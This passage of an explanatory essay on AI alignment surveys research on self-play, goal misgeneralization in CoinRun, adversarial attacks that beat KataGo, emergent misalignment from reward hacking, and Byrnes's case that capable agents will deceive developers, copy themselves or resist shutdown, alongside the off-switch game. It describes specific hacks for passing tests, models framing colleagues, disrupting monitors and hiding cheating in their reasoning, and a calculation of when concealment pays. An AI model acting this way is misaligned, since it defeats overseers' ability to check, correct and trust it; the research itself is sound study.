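Researchers have since applied self-play to language models. Bo Liu and colleagues reported in *SPIRAL* (2025) that models trained on simple zero-sum games, such as noughts and crosses and a small form of poker, also got better at mathematics problems. Such improvements give developers a reason to use self-play widely. Its effect on cooperation and honesty depends on what the models are competing for.

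In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou had copies of a language model compete for an audience. The copies wrote rival sales pitches, election messages or social media posts, simulated readers chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the readers' choices. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%. In the election setting, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. Both increases in deception occurred even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Language models played the readers, so the figures may not carry over to human audiences, but the cause is familiar, since the training rewarded persuasion and gave no reward for following the instruction to be truthful.

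*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), by Dereck Piche and colleagues, examined games in which two players can both gain by cooperating but each is tempted to exploit the other. Language models tend to cooperate in such games at first, presumably because they learned from human text. After ordinary reinforcement learning against each other, they became opportunistic. A different algorithm, which accounts for how one player's actions affect what the other learns, produced models that cooperated and were hard to exploit.

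Zero-sum self-play can also be used to make a model safer. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Mickel Liu and colleagues had one model play both an attacker, who writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and a defender, who tries to answer safely. If training reached the equilibrium, the minimax argument would apply and the defender would be safe against any attacker. In practice, the defender became more robust than defenders trained against a fixed set of attacks. But the guarantee covers only what the reward measures. Another language model judged which answers were safe, so an unsafe answer that it mistook for safe would count as a success.

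### Does winning teach care for others?

AlphaZero's reward gave it no reason to care how its opponent fared. In a two-player zero-sum game, anything that helps one player hurts the other equally. If AlphaZero had sometimes let its opponent win out of something like kindness, it would have received less reward, and training would have removed the habit. The reward didn't encourage cruelty either, so it favoured the indifference that Byrnes expects from such learners.

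*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* attributes people's kindness to social instincts that evolution built into them. It also predicts that training will turn a rule such as "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Sophy's penalties partly fit this worry, because they depended on contact that the game could detect.

An advocate of experience-driven learning can answer that the open world is not zero-sum, so an agent that learns there will find that cooperation pays. A standard example shows how. Two players each earn 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse. If only one refuses, that player earns 5 and the other 0. Suppose that your partner cooperates until you refuse once and then refuses for ever, and that after each round there is a probability γ of another. Then

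cooperating always earns 3 / (1 − γ)
refusing from the start earns 5 + γ / (1 − γ)

Cooperating earns at least as much as refusing when γ is 0.5 or more. At γ = 0.9, cooperating earns 30 points and refusing earns 14. An agent that maximizes only its own score will learn to cooperate here if it explores enough during training to discover this.

But this cooperation depends on the partner's ability to retaliate. If the partner always cooperates, the agent earns 50 points at γ = 0.9 by refusing every time. The agent would treat a large supplier well and cheat a customer who will never find out. An agent that acts for its owner among strangers would deal with many people in the customer's position.

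Strouse and colleagues' cooking agent suggests a better reply. It gave way to people and followed their lead because it shared their reward and had trained with many kinds of partner. For many purposes such considerate behaviour is enough, whether or not the agent cares about people, and the experiment produced it without any human data. The approach worked because every soup counted equally for both cooks. When an agent negotiates a price or competes for a job on its owner's behalf, there is no shared score, and its designers have to decide how much the other person's loss should count.

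## What a trained system pursues outside its training conditions

Even if the designers settle how much other people's losses should count and write a reward function that scores everything correctly, an agent trained on that reward may learn to pursue something else.

### How a value function can depart from the reward

Like AlphaZero, any agent that plans ahead judges its plans with a learned value function until a reward arrives. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that training pulls the value function towards the reward in situations the agent meets, but the two can differ in unfamiliar ones.

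This can happen even if the reward contains no error. Suppose an agent in a video game earns 10 points for reaching a coin, and in every training level the coin lies beside a wall. Its value function is a weighted sum of two signals:

V = a × (coin signal) + b × (wall signal)

The coin signal is 1 when the agent is at the coin. The wall signal is 2 when the agent is at the wall, because a wall is larger and easier to detect. Every training level ends with both signals on, so training requires only that a + 2b = 10, where a is the weight on the coin signal and b is the weight on the wall signal. The weights a = 10 and b = 0 would satisfy this, and so would a = 0 and b = 5. A standard training algorithm that starts with both weights at 0 changes each in proportion to its signal, and ends with a = 2 and b = 4. A coin without a wall is then worth 2, and a wall without a coin is worth 8. The estimate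 was right at the end of every training level, but the agent will walk past a coin to reach a wall.

If the agent keeps training in the new levels, the missing reward at the wall will correct the estimate. Byrnes points out that this correction comes too late for some plans, such as copying the agent to another computer or editing its reward function.

He also argues that a value function can prevail over the reward. He thinks human brains learn in a similar way, and gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would be rewarding, but they have learned to assign a negative value to taking it, so they never get the reward that might change their minds. Some people with an addiction take a medicine such as naltrexone, which he describes as editing their own reward function. This is sensible for the person, but a programmer who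 had written that reward function would find the behaviour hard to predict.

Agents that invent strategies are especially exposed to this problem. *AI Finds A Way* credits reward-driven learning with strategies that have no human precedent, such as AlphaGo's Move 37. The more original a plan is, the less likely it is that the estimates behind it have been checked against past rewards.

### A coin at the end of the level

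*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

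Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which an agent dies or gets stuck. To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. Either it was pursuing some reward function, perhaps the wrong one, or it was following a fixed rule without any aim. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system earns little reward in the new setting and

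p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

where p_agent is the probability of the path if the system has some goal, averaged over many possible goals, and p_device is its probability if the system has none. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a program which walked to the goal's old location was pursuing something. For a program that had memorised one route and got lost from a new starting point, the probability was 0.07. The test needs a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments.

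The CoinRun agents had a policy that chose moves and a value function that helped to train it. Across 950 images, the value function gave its highest ratings at the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let agents pass through the end wall, the value was highest just before the wall, but the policy kept moving right and went through it in all 114 cases. The value function had learned to favour the wall and the policy to go right, so the researchers could not have predicted the agent's behaviour from the value function.

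Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line was in the way. Both choices were consistent with the training reward, which had never separated colour from shape. In another task, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, but when they became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

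More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In the weighted-sum example, any levels that separate the coin from the wall leave a = 10 and b = 0 as the only exact fit. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent that kept learning in the new levels, without any information about reward, pursued the coin correctly.

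The first two remedies work because the researchers knew which features to separate. A general agent meets far more features that happen to accompany reward. Suppose a customer-service agent earns reward only when it solves a customer's problem, and in training every solved problem ends with a closed ticket. The agent may learn to solve problems or to close tickets, and its training scores will be the same either way.

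### What AlphaZero learned about chess

Chess has misleading features too, since the side with more pieces usually wins but not always. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) examined the network to see how much it relied on features like this. The team, from DeepMind and Google, included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

They took a long list of human chess concepts, including 116 they had programmed themselves and others from Stockfish's evaluation code. For each concept, they tried to predict its value from the 16,384 numbers that one layer of the network produces for a position. The prediction was a weighted sum

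c ≈ w · z + b

where z is the list of numbers, w the weights and b a constant. A penalty kept most of the weights at zero, so that the formula could not simply memorise the examples. The researchers fitted it on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others. They repeated this for every layer and at many points in training. They could predict many concepts more accurately from the inner layers than from the board itself, so the network was computing something close to them, although it had never seen a human game.

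They then tried to predict the network's value estimate from the concepts. Early in training, material (the pieces each side has) was the main predictor, and king safety and mobility became important only relatively late. The value function therefore relied first on a crude proxy for winning and later on better ones. Self-play probably drove this change, because it keeps producing games in which the side with more pieces loses. In CoinRun, researchers had to add such counterexamples by hand.

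McGrath and colleagues say that this method shows correlation, not cause, so the network may contain a concept without using it. It also finds only concepts that somebody thought to look for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) therefore searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that were new to people and used puzzles to teach them to four leading grandmasters. The paper also describes a difference in objectives. AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions accurately assuming optimal play, while a person may choose a slightly worse move because a particular opponent is likely to answer it badly.

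Neither study found AlphaZero pursuing an unrelated goal, but neither could have detected a goal about the world outside chess. The network's input is 119 grids of 8 by 8 numbers that describe the pieces, the side to move, castling rights, repetitions and move counts. The input contains nothing about people or computers, so the network's internals reveal no more about open-world goals than its games do.

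### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Self-play does not find every way to beat the program it trains, even within a board game. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. The opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies during search.

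The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after using 0.13% of the computing power spent on training KataGo. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick with a rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. Its results depended on how many simulations KataGo ran for each move:

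| KataGo's simulations per move | Version | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 simulations is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary plays badly and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading it to build a large group of stones in a ring, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its winning probability at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

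One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's method from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs.

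KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further, and it won 47% of games against the improved program at 4,096 simulations.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. One was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. Another alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, so that KataGo kept meeting new adversaries. The last replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a transformer, the design behind language models. They trained new adversaries against each:

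| Defence | New attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
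| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones and then cannot recapture, because a rule against repeating positions forbids it. Some attacks win less often when KataGo searches more. The long ring attack won 4% of games at 4,096 simulations, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the first ring attack in the table won 27% at 65,536.

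Most of the successful attacks were versions of the same ring. People see only minor differences between the versions and find them all easy to defend against, but training KataGo on one version did not reliably protect it against the next. The transformer result makes the network's design an unlikely cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against an opponent with its own strength and reasoning may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake.

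The defences did make KataGo harder to attack, and protecting it against any one fixed attack took little computation. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws in the three years before a trained adversary found them with a small fraction of KataGo's training budget.

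### Did KataGo lack skill or pursue the wrong goal?

KataGo was rewarded for winning but lost the ring games, so the simplest description is that it misjudged the position. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization also requires a system to pursue some other goal competently, and nobody has identified another goal that losing a ring of stones would serve. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* supports this reading, suggesting that the attacks push the collapse so many moves ahead that the network does not detect it.

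The adversary won less often as KataGo ran more simulations, which also suggests that KataGo misjudged positions rather than pursued a different goal. A program with a different goal should get better at reaching it when it can plan further. However, deeper search also reaches more finished games, where the rules supply the true result. This would correct a mistaken goal as well as a mistaken judgement, so the test is suggestive at best.

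The other reading defines a system's goal as whatever its value function rates highly. KataGo steered towards positions that its network rated as almost certain wins, and it reached them, so on this reading it achieved its goal and the goal was wrong. But this definition would make every misjudgement an alignment failure, including a beginner's blunder, so the term would no longer distinguish the dangerous cases.

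The early passes are harder to classify. The adversary had scattered stones inside KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and give KataGo the points, but under the computer rules used in its training, KataGo did not get them. One could say that KataGo played for a slightly different idea of winning, or that it had not learned the scoring rule properly.

On balance these were failures of skill, so the systems still have no known alignment failures. But the underlying fault resembles the one in CoinRun, where the value function was also wrong in situations that training had not covered. The worst result of a wrong estimate in Go is a lost game, but an open-world agent with a wrong estimate may be skilled enough to achieve something its designers did not want, as the CoinRun agent did when it reached the end of the level.

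### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Language models can generalise from a reward in a way AlphaZero could not. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which had learned to hack the reward in coding tasks also behaved badly in tests unrelated to coding. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from narrow training "emergent misalignment".

Anthropic had not published the model or the details of its training. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute therefore repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026). They used two sizes of Olmo 3, whose developers publish every stage of its training, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The models had 7 billion to 120 billion parameters.

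The training tasks were programming problems, most of them so hard that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%. A model received most of its reward for writing a program that passed the tests. The researchers left three ways to pass without solving the problem. A program could return an object that counts as equal to any answer, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report.

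In some runs the prompt described these loopholes and told the model not to use them. In others the prompt contained no hint, but the model had first trained on about 70,000 invented news articles, research papers and blog posts that described the loopholes. As a control, the researchers also ran the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed.

When the prompt described the loopholes, all four models learned to exploit them under most training settings, despite the instruction. When the knowledge came only from the invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did. The researchers then tested the models for misconduct, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. One test examined whether a model would frame a colleague, and another whether it would disrupt a system that monitors it. For the Olmo models that had read the invented documents,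 the rates of misconduct were:

| Model and run | Average over all tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| 7 billion parameters, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| 32 billion parameters, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| 32 billion parameters, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the misconduct came from a single test, and the rate of misconduct varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting point. Some of the misconduct had causes other than cheating. The control version of the smaller Olmo model also drifted slightly towards misconduct, so the smaller model's increase was less clearly significant than the larger model's. In most runs, Golechha and colleagues tested the model just after its cheating had peaked, so their results may overstate the rate of misconduct at other points. They conclude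 that reward hacking appeared consistently in their experiments but did not consistently spread to other behaviour.

Anthropic had also tried to stop the spread with "inoculation" prompts, which change how the instructions present the cheating. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, a forum post, reports that the prompts worked. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions, including one that asked the model to hack and one that said hacking was acceptable. The model learned to cheat under all of them, and the inoculation prompts produced the highest rates of framing colleagues and disrupting monitors. Golechha and colleagues describe their results as less clear than Anthropic's.

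Another training setting penalised the model for moving too far from its starting point, as the Diplomacy program Diplodocus was penalised for departing from human play. Models trained without the penalty showed more misconduct. But models trained with it often described an honest attempt at the problem in their written reasoning while cheating in their answers. Developers who read the reasoning to catch misconduct could miss it, so the lower rate is less reassuring than it looks. The comparison with and without the penalty rests on a few runs.

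Golechha and colleagues suggest that cheating spreads when a model generalises from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". The forum post similarly suggests that the model infers from its training what role it is playing. It cites Taylor and colleagues, whose models were trained to hack rewards in harmless tasks, such as writing poetry, and then produced fantasies about dictatorship. Both explanations require a system that already connects cheating with other bad conduct, a connection language models learn from human text. AlphaZero would have had no such connection if it had exploited a bug in its chess software.

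### Human text as a confound

AlphaZero and today's agents differ in both their environment and their training. AlphaZero worked in a closed domain and learned only from its own games. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face worked on real computers and were first trained on human text, which gave them knowledge of the world and human-like habits.

| | Closed domain | Open world |
|---|---|---|
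| No human text | AlphaZero: no known alignment failure | No established example; Ineffable Intelligence's superlearner might become one |
| Human text first | AlphaProof: no known alignment failure | OpenAI's agents: tampering with tests, the attack on Hugging Face |

The top-right cell, which matters most to anyone hoping to build an open-world AlphaZero, is empty. We can use evidence from text-trained agents instead only if we know whether human text made their behaviour better or worse.

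Byrnes thinks that training on text makes a system's behaviour much better. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text and then produces what it predicts, so learning what people do leads directly to doing the same. A reinforcement learner does not copy people in this way. If it sees a man queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing leads to ice cream, which is useful if it already wants ice cream, but it does not come to want to queue because others do. Byrnes therefore thinks that the mildness of present models is no evidence of how agents trained mainly on reward will behave. He also sees small but growing amounts of ruthless behaviour as reinforcement learning takes up a larger part of language model training. OpenAI's finding that its agents' probing increased during a training run fits this view.

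Readers of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* asked Byrnes whether the human influence on language models would last. One commenter noted that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of training, which makes it less certain that models owe their abilities mainly to imitation. Byrnes answered that selection by results would dilute the human influence, and he based this on a thought experiment. He imagines millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks whether they would invent new sciences and industries, as humanity did. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would accumulate, so he thinks the choice would have to depend on results.

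The commenter replied that people in the same box would also judge ideas by results, and that their social instincts would keep them from becoming ruthless. A model that imitated people closely enough might have those instincts too. Byrnes doubts that imitation goes that far. He thinks a model can imitate someone who knows a branch of mathematics, but not the month of learning that got them there, at least not in a way that would carry over to a new subject. The commenter agreed that developers would probably make such a system ruthless by accident. They still disagree about whether human-like motives can survive a long period of learning from results, and no experiment described in the exchange tests this.

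Other researchers suspect that models can also learn misconduct from text. In the experiment by Golechha and colleagues, the two larger models, with 32 and 120 billion parameters, misbehaved significantly more after training on the invented documents, before any reinforcement learning. The two smaller models did not, and Anthropic had found no such effect in its own model. Golechha and colleagues also suggest that adding documents about AI safety to a model's training text might make the spread worse, because the model would more firmly associate cheating with being a dangerous AI. They have not tested this.

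Reading about misconduct is not enough to make a model cheat routinely. After training on the invented documents, models mentioned the specific hacks in 25 to 30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, up from 0 to 7%. But without a hint in the prompt, they almost never used the hacks until reinforcement learning rewarded doing so. In this experiment, models learned about the hacks mainly from text and became inclined to use them mostly through reward. Human text contains both ordinary decency and many descriptions of villains, so training on it could easily restrain a model in familiar situations and still give it a bad role to adopt once training rewards cheating.

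### Comparisons that could separate the effects

One useful experiment would vary the text and the loopholes independently. Let m(T, H) be the rate of misconduct in unrelated tests after reinforcement learning, where T is the text the model started from, and H is 1 if the training tasks have loopholes and 0 if they do not. For a given text, the effect of being able to cheat is

m(T, 1) − m(T, 0)

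If T₁ is ordinary text and T₂ is the same text without descriptions of misbehaving AI systems, the effect of those descriptions on the spread is

[m(T₁, 1) − m(T₁, 0)] − [m(T₂, 1) − m(T₂, 0)]

Suppose the four rates were 12%, 4%, 7% and 3%. Cheating would add 8 points with ordinary text and 4 points with filtered text, so the descriptions would account for half of the spread. Subtracting the rates from runs without loopholes is important because models can drift towards misconduct even without them, as the smaller Olmo model did. Researchers could build most of this experiment with the published Olmo checkpoints, but they would have to retrain the base model to filter the text properly.

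The experiment would still leave out agents that never saw human text. They could not read a programming problem, and would fail the tests for misconduct only because they could not understand them. A fair comparison needs a task that both kinds of learner can master, such as sorting files on a simulated computer with a few dozen commands and a scoring program that the agent can reach and alter. Researchers could start one agent from scratch and another from human text, then train both with the same reward until they sorted the files equally well by honest means.

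They could then count how often each agent altered the scoring program. They should also record harm that earns no reward, such as deleting another user's files when a slightly longer route would avoid it. If the agent without text altered the score and deleted files much more often, that would directly support Byrnes, and the behaviour of today's language models would be too optimistic a guide to a superlearner's. If the two agents behaved alike, the environment would matter more than the text. If the text-trained agent did worse, the likely reason would be its knowledge of how computers and cheating work, and training without human data would look safer than Byrnes expects, at least on small tasks.

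## Correcting a system that behaves badly

Researchers who ran that experiment could switch off an agent that altered its score, repair the scoring program and train the agent again. Developers of game-playing programs have always worked this way, so the programs' clean record partly reflects how easily developers could correct them.

### The debugging loop

Developers train an agent and see what it does. If it isn't what they had in mind, they turn the agent off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop". For the boat that circled a lagoon, he suggests rewarding it for passing points along the course, or deleting the targets. Sony's researchers repeated this loop several times with Sophy's collision penalties.

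Correcting a fault can be slow, as it was with KataGo's weakness against ring-shaped groups of stones, but that delay did little harm, partly because KataGo could not hide the fault. A program like KataGo or AlphaZero receives a description of the board and considers moves and replies. Its developers can switch it off between games without changing anything in either game, so its plans cannot take the developers into account.

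A simple inequality makes the difference from other agents clearer. Suppose an agent will earn G if it pursues its aim to the end and nothing if its developers stop it. They will stop it with probability q if it acts openly. By hiding what it is doing, it can lower that probability to q′ at a cost of c. Hiding pays when

(q − q′)G > c

AlphaZero's moves have no effect on whether its developers switch it off, so q′ equals q and hiding never pays, however large G is. Now take an agent with G = 100 and q = 0.6, which earns 40 on average by acting openly. If it is bad at hiding, with q′ = 0.5 and c = 20, it earns 30 by trying, so it acts openly and its developers can correct it. If it becomes good at hiding, with q′ = 0.1 and c = 5, it earns 85. The agent has the same aim and the same developers in both cases, and only its skill has changed. (These numbers are invented.)

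### Why Byrnes expects the loop to fail

Byrnes argues that the loop will work for quite a while and then fail in a "catastrophic and irreversible way". His argument has five steps, paraphrased here:

1. Nobody has solved reward hacking or goal misgeneralisation in general, so some trained agents will pursue things their developers don't want.
2. Developers switch off or edit such agents when they notice.
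3. Developers will eventually build agents that plan very well in the real world. Good planners prepare for obstacles, as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch.
4. Such an agent will recognise that its developers may switch it off or edit it, and that this is an obstacle to its aim.
5. It will be able to do something about the obstacle, for example by deceiving its developers, gathering resources or copying itself to other computers.

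The first two steps describe present practice. The third fits the agents that Silver and Sutton propose, which would pursue goals for months or years. Byrnes considers whether developers could avoid the problem by rewarding an agent only for short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. He thinks this might help but would give up the long-term planning that makes such agents attractive. He points out that another group at DeepMind, working on a technique called MONA, treats long-term strategies that people don't understand as a danger, while Silver and Sutton treat them as a benefit.

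The claim that an agent will foresee its own correction needs more support. Trial and error cannot teach an agent much about being switched off, because it stops learning at that moment. It would have to predict the event from human text or a learned model of the world. Silver and Sutton want their agents to have such a model, and a good one would include the people who run the computer.

Whether an agent could also prevent the correction depends on how capable it is and how well its developers have secured their systems. Byrnes expects there may be warning signs, such as an agent that tries to conceal dangerous behaviour and fails. He fears that developers would train away the visible behaviour and congratulate themselves. One commenter on his essay suggested Silver might reply that developers will be able to go round the loop many times before any system can do irreparable harm. Another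 wrote that an early failure would be useful because it would force companies to invest in alignment, and that a very late one would leave time to use AI for alignment research. The dangerous case is a failure between these two, after AI can automate AI research but before it can automate alignment research.

Byrnes also claims that developers have controlled game-playing systems rather than aligned them. By alignment he means giving a system good intentions, and by control he means preventing it from carrying out bad ones. The program that won five-in-a-row by crashing its opponent had winning as its only objective. This was tolerable because the program had no model of the outside world and its developers could patch each exploit after it appeared. Byrnes adds that researchers have been able to study such systems for decades without finding a way to make them care about people, so he doubts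 that seeing a more powerful one misbehave will make the solution obvious.

The description fits AlphaZero, except that within chess it was aligned as well as contained, because its reward matched exactly what its designers wanted from a chess program. It was harmless to everything outside chess only because it was contained.

In the comments, Byrnes describes a form of containment in which a person holds a button that gives an agent its reward, and presses it only after checking that the agent's work succeeded. If the task were to earn a billion dollars, the owner could wait until the money had arrived and lawyers had looked into where it came from. Byrnes thinks this would work, and make a lot of money, until the agent became able to seize the button. The commenter he was arguing with replied that if a highly capable agent could have seized the button for a year and didn't, that would be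 a reason for optimism. Byrnes agreed, but said he was describing an agent that couldn't seize it. Good behaviour from such an agent is as weak a test of its aims as AlphaZero's games are.

### The off-switch game

Byrnes's argument assumes an agent that regards correction as an obstacle. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked under what conditions a capable agent would instead want people to be able to switch it off. They describe a robot that is considering some action. The action is worth U to a human, who knows U, but the robot is uncertain about it. The robot wants whatever is best for the human and has three choices:

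- It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

If π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

Δ is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative, and the robot leaves its off switch working when Δ is positive.

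Suppose the robot believes that its plan is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If it acts at once, the average value is 7 − 6 = 1. If it waits and the human always decides correctly, the good plan goes ahead and the human stops the bad one, so the average is 7. The incentive to wait is therefore 6. If the human instead decides wrongly with probability e in either case, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, which is better than acting at once as long as e is below about 46%.

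The result changes as the robot becomes more confident in its plan:

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate above which the robot bypasses the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad for the human. A robot that is certain of the plan's value will wait only if the human never makes a mistake. They don't think this is always bad, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

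They also model a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. This human allows a plan worth U with probability π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5, the human wrongly stops a plan worth 10 about 12% of the time, but wrongly allows one worth −20 only about 2% of the time. Such oversight can be valuable even when the human often makes small errors.

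The off-switch game gives Byrnes's opponents some support, because in it skill at planning does not by itself make an agent resist correction. A skilled planner that is unsure what people want will treat the switch as a source of information. But the robot in the game is trying to do what is best for the human, and Byrnes objects that nobody knows how to write a reward function that produces this aim. If a fitness coach earns reward for steps, a user's decision to switch it off gives it no information about how to raise the step count. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this situation to being struck by lightning. If an agent is switched off for reasons unrelated to the value of its plan, waiting for the human's decision is never better than the best of its other options.

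An agent's uncertainty may also decrease over time. As it learns from experience, it should become more confident about what its user wants, which moves it down the table. This does little harm if its confidence is justified, but a confident agent that is wrong will bypass the person who could have corrected it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about a robot that is too sure of what an irrational human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a robot that estimates the human's preferences with a machine-learning model. When the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences, so the paper advises against building such systems with models that ignore uncertainty. All these results come from games with a single decision, while a real agent and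 its developers would interact repeatedly.

### A reward that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton's proposal has something in common with the off-switch game, because it treats a user's dissatisfaction as evidence that the reward is wrong. They call it bi-level optimisation. In a simplified form, the reward is a weighted sum of measurements x₁, x₂ and so on:

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

At the lower level, the agent finds the behaviour that earns the most reward for the current weights w. At the upper level, a second process changes the weights to raise the user's reported satisfaction. The agent can learn from thousands of measurements for each user report, which is why Silver and Sutton say that a small amount of human data may support a large amount of autonomous learning.

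The fitness coach shows how this could work and how it could fail. Let x₁ be steps, and let x₂ be the fall in resting heart rate:

| Plan | Steps | Fall in heart rate | Reward with weights 1 and 0 | Reward with weights 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User exercises | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Tracker on a paint shaker | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Tracker on a keen runner | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

Suppose the agent has thought only of the first two plans. With weights of 1 and 0, it chooses the paint shaker. The user gets no fitter and complains, the upper level raises the weight on heart rate to 3, and the agent switches to coaching. This is the debugging loop, run automatically without switching anything off. But adjusting the weights stops working once the agent thinks of the runner, whose readings are higher on both measurements, so no choice of positive weights makes honest coaching the better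 plan.

Byrnes raises the general form of this problem. He imagines a user with a "good" button and a "bad" button, and a process that uses this feedback to choose among reward functions with a hundred adjustable weights. If every one of those reward functions leads a powerful agent to behave dangerously, he argues, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help. He calls the set "a 100-dimensional snake pit". He admits he may have misread the proposal, which is brief.

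The objection depends on every setting being bad. Byrnes supports that claim with examples and a challenge to name a counterexample, but doesn't prove it. The claim is false for weak agents. Sony's team found penalties that made Sophy race acceptably, and the coach behaved well until it thought of the runner. So the disagreement is again about what happens as agents find more plans.

On Google DeepMind's podcast in April 2025, the presenter, Hannah Fry, pointed out to Silver that an agent told to minimise her resting heart rate could succeed by bringing it to zero. Silver answered that people could give feedback at the upper level, for example by saying that they were starting to feel uncomfortable. He applied this to the thought experiment about a machine that turns the whole world into paperclips. A system whose overall goal was human well-being would detect people's distress as soon as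 it made too many paperclips, he said, and would change what it was optimising. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers, and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

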